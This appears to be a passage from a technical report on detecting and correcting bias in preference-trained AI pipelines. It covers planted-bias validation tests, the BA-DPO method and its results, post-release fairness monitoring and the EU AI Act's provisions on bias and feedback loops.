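Running a repair through the whole diagram can reveal side effects. Creager and colleagues simulated a credit bureau that raised every low score to 600, so more applicants from the disadvantaged group got loans. When the bank's threshold for that group was below 600, the group's average outcome got worse, because many of the new borrowers couldn't repay and their scores fell.

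The two-group model has no arrow for what the system learns about B from serving it, so $m$ stays at 0.6. In Baumann's simulation, a recommender began by underestimating one group's interest in its content, but the data it gathered from use removed the error after about 50,000 steps. If something similar happened here, with the first retention function, $m$ would rise to 1 and the gap would fall from 2.47 to 1.96 without any repair. An analyst who had left out that arrow would credit the improvement to whatever the developer changed at the time.

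## Checking the analysis and monitoring the system afterwards

An analysis of a whole pipeline can match every figure the developer has and still attribute a gap to the wrong stage, because faults at different stages can produce the same gap. In a real pipeline nobody knows the true cause, so running the analysis there can't show how often it is wrong. An analyst can estimate that by putting known faults into a copy of the pipeline and checking whether the analysis traces each one to the right stage.

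### Planting a bias of known size

The analyst plants a bias at one stage, reruns all the later stages, and gives the results to a colleague who doesn't know where the bias is. The kind of bias planted has to be different for each stage.

| Stage | What to plant | What a correct analysis should find |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Delete half of one group's judgments at random | Under-sampling by half, with no change in the group's tastes |
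| Fit | Let simulated judges react to their workload, then hide workload from the model | Misfit that more data won't remove |
| Aggregation | Add a copy of every judgment from one group | Double weight for that group |
| Labels | Shift choices towards one trait by a known amount | A tilt of that size in the reward |
| Feedback | Remove simulated users according to a known retention function | The growth factor that the function implies |

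Planting each fault in several sizes tests whether the analysis can measure a bias as well as detect it. An analyst can correct estimates of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 when the true sizes are 1, 2 and 3, but not estimates of 1 for all three. Some runs should contain two faults, since faults in a pipeline interact.

Other runs should contain no bias, so that the analyst can count false alarms. The analyst can create these runs by shuffling the group labels between people, so that the groups differ only by chance. Each person's judgments must stay together, because shuffling single judgments would break up the personal habits that produce chance gaps and make false alarms look too rare. If 20 of these runs produce no false alarms, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 runs without a false alarm. Checking five stages, each with a 5% risk, gives a 23% chance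 of at least one false alarm if the checks are independent.

### Sixty simulated annotators

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) ran a planted-bias test on preference training in *BA-DPO*. Their method, bias-adjusted DPO, estimates the annotators' biases while it trains the policy. The researchers took 7,177 pairs of answers from a public dataset and signed most of them with names. The first names came from published lists used to study discrimination, and each suggested a gender and a race. In a fifth of the pairs, the two answers differed only in the signature, so only the name could make one preferable.

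Sixty simulated annotators, in three classes of 20, gave four judgments per pair. Their choices depended on each answer's quality score and on a personal bias towards certain names. The average bias was about one point on the Bradley-Terry scale, enough to turn an even choice into a 73:27 split. All three classes favoured women's names to a similar degree. Two classes favoured names common among Black Americans, and the third leaned slightly against them.

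BA-DPO gives annotator $k$ a bias $\theta_k$ and models their choices as

$$P_k(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) + \theta_k\,[\delta(y_1) - \delta(y_2)]\big)$$

where $\delta$ is 1 if the answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. If an annotator with a positive $\theta_k$ picks the answer with the trait, their bias explains part of the choice, so the choice changes the policy less than it would in ordinary DPO. A choice against the bias changes the policy more. The finished policy doesn't use the $\theta_k$ values. A simpler "pooled" version learns one bias for everybody, so it doesn't need to know who made each judgment.

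The starting model was close to even on both traits. The table shows the probability the model gave to each kind of name before and after training with the pooled version of BA-DPO.

| Trait and model size | Before | After DPO | After BA-DPO | Share of DPO's shift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's name, 0.5 billion parameters | 49.8% | 96.4% | 54.9% | 89% |
| Black-coded name, 0.5 billion | 51.7% | 99.1% | 60.8% | 81% |
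| Woman's name, 8 billion | 46.5% | 96.7% | 49.2% | 95% |
| Black-coded name, 8 billion | 52.1% | 98.6% | 55.5% | 93% |

After signatures were removed from the answers, an automatic judge rated those from models trained with BA-DPO about as highly as those from models trained with DPO. A third model of about 7 billion parameters gave similar results.

The test also shows how an analyst could underestimate a bias. In the ideal solution with β at 0.1, a one-point bias would raise the share of women's names above 99.99%, but training stopped at 96.4%. An analyst who used the ideal formula to infer the bias from the trained policy would have estimated a reward lead of 0.33 points, about a third of the bias the researchers had introduced.

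The version of BA-DPO with a separate bias for each annotator did better. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the planted biases for gender and 0.98 for race. But the three classes' average race biases were 2.62, 1.11 and −0.34, and the estimates were 1.90, 0.83 and −0.22. These are in the right order, but their magnitudes are too small by a quarter to a third. Correlation doesn't measure this kind of error, and would be just as high if every estimate were half the true value.

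The pooled version removed less of the race shift in the smaller model because the classes disagreed. On pairs that differed only in race, they chose the Black-coded name roughly 91%, 71% and 41% of the time. The average of about 67% corresponds to a bias of 0.7, well below the average planted bias of 1.13. The bias that this estimate missed stayed in the policy.

Other methods failed in ways that would have been hard to notice on real data. One method that sorts annotators into types put 54 to 58 of the 60 into a single type, even though there were three equal classes. Group-DRO, which gives more weight to groups with high losses, removed only 4% to 18% of the shifts, because a bias that every group shares doesn't appear as a disagreement between groups. BA-DPO needs a complete list of traits. When the list included only gender, the method removed just 28% of the gender shift and almost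 none of the race shift.

The choice of measure mattered too. When the small starting model wrote actual signatures, 79% of them had Black-coded names, although its probabilities were nearly even. Many of these names begin with the same few letters, which the sampling method favoured. DPO then raised the share of all answers with a Black-coded name by 15 points. To test whether chance could explain this increase, Ferrara and colleagues randomly reassigned the names to categories 1,000 times. In 95% of the reassignments, the shift fell between −37 and +35 points, so counting signatures couldn't distinguish the planted bias from noise. The researchers therefore measured probabilities over all 89 first names.

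The test favoured BA-DPO because the simulated annotators followed the same formula that the method fits. The main experiments all contained a bias, so they don't provide a false-alarm rate.

### Real annotators in MultiPref

To test the method on human judgments, Ferrara and colleagues used MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 annotators compared answers, with four judging each pair. After they removed ties, 30,847 judgments remained. Annotators chose the longer answer in 73% of pairs where one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other.

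DPO made the smaller model's answers 96 tokens longer on average and the larger model's 68 tokens longer (a token is a word or part of one). BA-DPO removed 45–51% of this increase. Nobody knows how much it should have removed, because a longer answer is sometimes better.

The researchers therefore also measured how well each policy's implicit reward predicted annotators' choices on unseen pairs of answers, and subtracted its accuracy on pairs with similar lengths from its accuracy on pairs with different lengths. After DPO, the difference was about 13 points for the smaller model and 9 for the larger one. BA-DPO reduced it to 2 points or less for the smaller model and 3–5 points for the larger one. R-DPO, which penalises length directly, removed more of the added length, but its difference was −4 points, so it had begun to favour short answers.

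A difference of zero isn't necessarily a success. In related runs on the smaller model, DPO predicted 64% of choices on pairs of different length and 52% on the others. With pooled BA-DPO, the figures were 53% and 52%. The policy no longer relied on length, but it predicted these annotators' choices barely better than chance.

The same measure revealed a formatting bias that an auditor would have missed by looking only at how often the model used formatting. DPO hardly changed how often the smaller model used Markdown, but the model's accuracy was 7 points higher on pairs where only one answer had Markdown formatting. BA-DPO brought this difference close to zero.

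### Why votes can't reveal a bias that everyone shares

Suppose Ana and Ben judge pairs of answers that are identical except for the name at the end. Ana picks the woman's name 82% of the time and Ben picks it 62% of the time. On the Bradley-Terry scale, their leanings are 1.5 and 0.5. Each leaning is the sum of two things, the real value $a$ of having a woman's name on the answer and the annotator's own bias:

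$$a + \theta_{\text{Ana}} = 1.5, \qquad a + \theta_{\text{Ben}} = 0.5$$

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that Ana's bias is one point greater than Ben's. But there are three unknowns and only two equations, so many explanations fit the votes equally well. The last column shows how often the ideal policy would use the woman's name if it started from an even split with β = 1.

| Explanation | Real value of the name | Ana's bias | Ben's bias | Policy's use of the woman's name |
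|---|---|---|---|---|
| The name has no value | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Ben is unbiased | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 62% |
| Their biases are opposite | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 73% |

With more votes, we could measure 1.5 and 0.5 more precisely, but that wouldn't help us choose between the rows. Adding annotators wouldn't help either, because each one adds one equation and one unknown.

Ferrara and colleagues prove this for any number of annotators and any reward function. An analyst can always add a constant to the score of every answer with the trait and subtract it from every annotator's bias without changing the probability of any vote. The votes do determine the differences between annotators' biases if all the annotators are connected by a chain of overlaps, where each overlap is a pair of answers that differs in the trait and was judged by both annotators. If Ana saw names only under poems and Ben saw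 them only under business letters, they could favor names to different degrees because names matter more in poems, so even the difference between their biases would be unknown.

The theorem limits any audit that relies only on labels. If stress makes every annotator favour answers that offer validation, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest it might, the labels will look the same as if validation really made answers better. If a panel leaves out a group whose tastes differ, no analysis of the panel's labels can show that its shared taste is unrepresentative.

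Evidence from outside the votes can sometimes settle the question. A developer can test whether long answers are really better by giving users long or short ones at random and checking who completes the task or understands the explanation. The developer can also vary annotators' working conditions at random to look for an effect. Ferrara and colleagues suggest adding judgments from annotators known to be unbiased. If Ben were known to be unbiased, the second row would be the answer, but it is hard to establish that he is unbiased without relying on the disputed votes.

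For other traits, the question is what ought to count. A developer can decide that the gender of a name shouldn't affect an answer's chances even if every user prefers women's names. Ferrara and colleagues call this a normative choice and recommend involving the people it affects. By default, BA-DPO keeps the trait about as common as it was in the starting model, including any bias that model already had. The alternative is to choose a target, such as an even split between men's and women's names. To reach a target rate $t$ from a current rate $p$, the reward for the trait has to change by

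$$c = \beta\left[\ln\frac{t}{1-t} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

After DPO, the larger model had women's names at 96.7%, so an even split with β at 0.1 requires a change of −0.34. The researchers tested such corrections on the smaller model, using its own answers and no annotators. The exact correction left women's names at 74%. After they adjusted for this shortfall, the rates averaged 50% for women's names and 47% for Black-coded names over three runs. This approach doesn't suit length and formatting, which have no obvious fair rate.

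### Retraining with one stage changed

A planted-bias test shows whether an analysis can work on a copy of the pipeline. To check the analysis's conclusions about the real pipeline, the developer can change a stage it identified as a source of the gap, rerun every later stage and measure the gap again. If the analysis attributes five points of the gap to the weights, retraining with corrected weights should remove about five points. The total amount of data should stay the same, because adding data could also explain an improvement.

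Each version needs several random seeds. If the gap varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, three seeds per version give a standard error of 1.2 points for the difference, which is too large to reliably detect a two-point effect. Nine seeds per version reduce it to 0.7. Published studies often use fewer than nine. Ferrara and colleagues used three, and on their third model they estimated that the pooled method removed between 19% and 77% of the added length (95% interval).

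Repairing a fault in the current pipeline and retraining measures how much the repair would help now. Adding the same fault to a clean pipeline can give a different figure, as the decomposition of the worked example showed, so the analysis has to predict the result for the starting point used in the test.

Research on fairness across whole pipelines offers some support for working stage by stage. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) describes one study in which some data-preparation steps, including sampling, increased bias, and another in which improving individual components made a recommender fairer overall. However, a repair may still not last in a pipeline with feedback, as the worked example showed with equal sampling rates.

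The field also lacks basic records of the choices developers make in their pipelines. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) argues that without this information, researchers can't study or correct the biases those choices introduce. It calls for documenting real pipelines and testing proposed repairs in a variety of working systems.

### Forecasts and experiments

An analysis that includes feedback should also predict the next round. The analyst writes down the expected gap and a range before the new version's results arrive, then compares this forecast with the outcome. A useful forecast should be more accurate than assuming no change.

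In the worked example, the gap starts at 1.87. With 2,000 users in each group, the straight-line retention function predicts a gap of 2.13 for the next round, and $e^{-R}$ predicts 2.74. One round could therefore rule out one of these functions, even though both fit the first version equally well.

Forecasts are less useful when the growth factor is close to 1. If one group has 100 more users than the other, a growth factor of 1.05 raises the difference to 105, and a factor of 0.95 lowers it to 95. But if each group has about 2,000 users and half of them stay, chance alone typically moves the difference by about 32 users, which is more than the 10 users separating the two forecasts.

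Experiments can measure the users' response more directly. A developer can randomly choose which users receive an improved version first and compare retention between the two versions within each group, without making the system worse for anyone. Detecting a rise in retention from 85% to 87% takes about 4,700 users per version from each group, by the sample-size formula used earlier.

A group may supply few judgments because the system rarely asks its members for them or because they rarely answer. The developer can find out which by randomly varying how often the system asks people, and whether it offers a rating button or a side-by-side comparison. If the group responds as readily as others when asked equally often, more requests will solve the problem; otherwise, they may only annoy people.

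Neither experiment covers the whole loop, because all the users share a model trained on everyone's data. To measure how a collection rule changes later versions of the model, the developer needs to train separate models. For example, if 20 conferences used the peer-review assistant, the developer could train a separate model for each, with ten conferences collecting judgments under equal quotas and ten under the old rule. The sample size would then be 20 conferences, regardless of how many reviewers took part.

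Some assumptions will remain uncertain, so the analyst should vary them, as in the worked example, and check whether the choice of repair changes. The Stanford chapter recommends simulating at least ten rounds, but slow growth can be hard to detect in ten rounds. A lead that grows by 2% a round is only 22% larger by then, so the growth factor is worth calculating as well.

### Monitoring after release

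Many of these checks are impossible if the developer didn't keep the right records. The Stanford chapter recommends logging the system's queries, predictions and suggestions together with their context and users' demographics. For preference training, a fuller list would be:

| Record | What it allows an analyst to check |
|---|---|
| Requests for feedback as well as responses, by group | Whether people were silent or the system didn't ask |
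| A pseudonymous ID for each judge, with their workload and recent tasks | Consistency, overlap between judges and the effects of working conditions |
| Every answer shown, and the model version that wrote it | Missing options and the effect of the model's own outputs on its data |
| Filters, weights and the people removed | Whether quality control excluded one group more than others |
| The reference policy, β and random seed for each version | Whether optimisation changed the gap |
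| When people joined and when they were last active | Retention, counted from each group's original members |

Each group's results should appear as a trend across versions, next to the amount of data they are based on. A group's complaints may fall only because its dissatisfied members have left.

#### Thresholds

The Stanford chapter suggests audits before deployment, at launch and every month afterwards, and an automatic review if the gap in quality between groups passes a threshold, such as twofold. A fixed ratio works badly when groups differ in size. If the true error rate is 10% for everyone and a small group supplies 20 ratings a month, chance alone will produce a measured rate of 20% or more in 13% of months. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then 82%. But a group with thousands of ratings and an error rate of 19% would not trigger a review, although the difference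 is real.

In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) proposes replacing fixed thresholds with statistical tests suited to each group's size, using a standard large-sample test for large groups and Bayesian inference for small ones. The method also gives the smallest disparity the data could reveal for each group. A monitor can then report "too little data" instead of "no problem", in which case the right response is to collect more judgments.

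Repeated testing also requires an adjustment. If a developer runs twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is 46%. Lowering each test's risk to 0.4% keeps the yearly risk below 5%. Developers should also check each group against the minimum quality they chose at the start, because a ratio between groups can stay constant while service gets worse for everyone.

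#### Privacy

Group labels and detailed logs can expose the people they describe. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating annotators' identifiers and their estimated biases as personal data. The Stanford chapter suggests sharing only totals and using differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures so they reveal little about any one person.

This noise affects small groups most. With a common method and a strong privacy setting (ε = 0.1), the noise in a published count has a standard deviation of about 14 people. That changes the percentage satisfied by about 0.3 points in a group of 5,000, but by 28 points in a group of 50. A weaker setting (ε = 1) reduces the change for the smaller group to about 3 points. Publishing new figures every month also weakens the privacy protection further. One solution is to let a few authorised analysts see the exact figures and add noise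 only to the published ones.

#### Who acts

Someone must have the authority to respond when a disparity appears. The Stanford chapter recommends freezing the rollout, then investigating and fixing the disparity. Freezing stops the new version from spreading, but if the old version has the same disparity, poorly served users will keep leaving. The person in charge therefore also needs the power to restore an earlier version, fix the groups' weights or pay for new judgments. It helps to agree in advance which finding leads to which action, because the team that built a version has an interest in explaining away its disparities.

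### What the EU AI Act says

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, so most general chatbots and writing assistants fall outside this rule. It is unclear whether a system "continues to learn" if its developer keeps each version fixed and trains the next one on users' feedback.

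*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union's July amendment, left Article 15 unchanged but postponed it. The requirements for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

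Providers of high-risk systems must also monitor them after release. According to one of the Act's recitals, this monitoring is a key way to deal with risks from systems that keep learning. Each provider needs a written monitoring plan, and the European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template. For systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, only the Commission's AI Office can now enforce the Act against the provider, with some exceptions.

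The amendment's new Article 4a lets providers and deployers of all AI systems and models use sensitive data to find and correct bias. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could do this. Those newly covered may do so only if the bias is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The article doesn't oblige developers to look for such bias.

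AI Act Explorer's *Article 4a* defines sensitive data to include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Age and gender aren't on the list, so a developer can compare those groups under ordinary data-protection law.

The Commission had proposed a looser test for using sensitive data. In January 2026, the EU's data-protection bodies recommended allowing it only when strictly necessary, as National Law Review reports, and lawmakers restored that standard, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The requirement to show that no other data would do, described earlier, applies to every system, whether or not it is high-risk. So do these conditions:

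- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example through pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The developer's records explain why the data was strictly necessary.

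Planted-bias tests can often avoid these conditions by using simulated people, but a developer measuring the real gap between religious or ethnic groups can't avoid them. The ban on access by other parties seems to prevent the developer from giving individual records to an outside auditor. Because of the deletion rule, a developer who corrects a gap may have to ask people for their group again to check a year later whether the gap has returned. Keeping anonymous group totals from each version would preserve the trend without keeping anyone's sensitive data.
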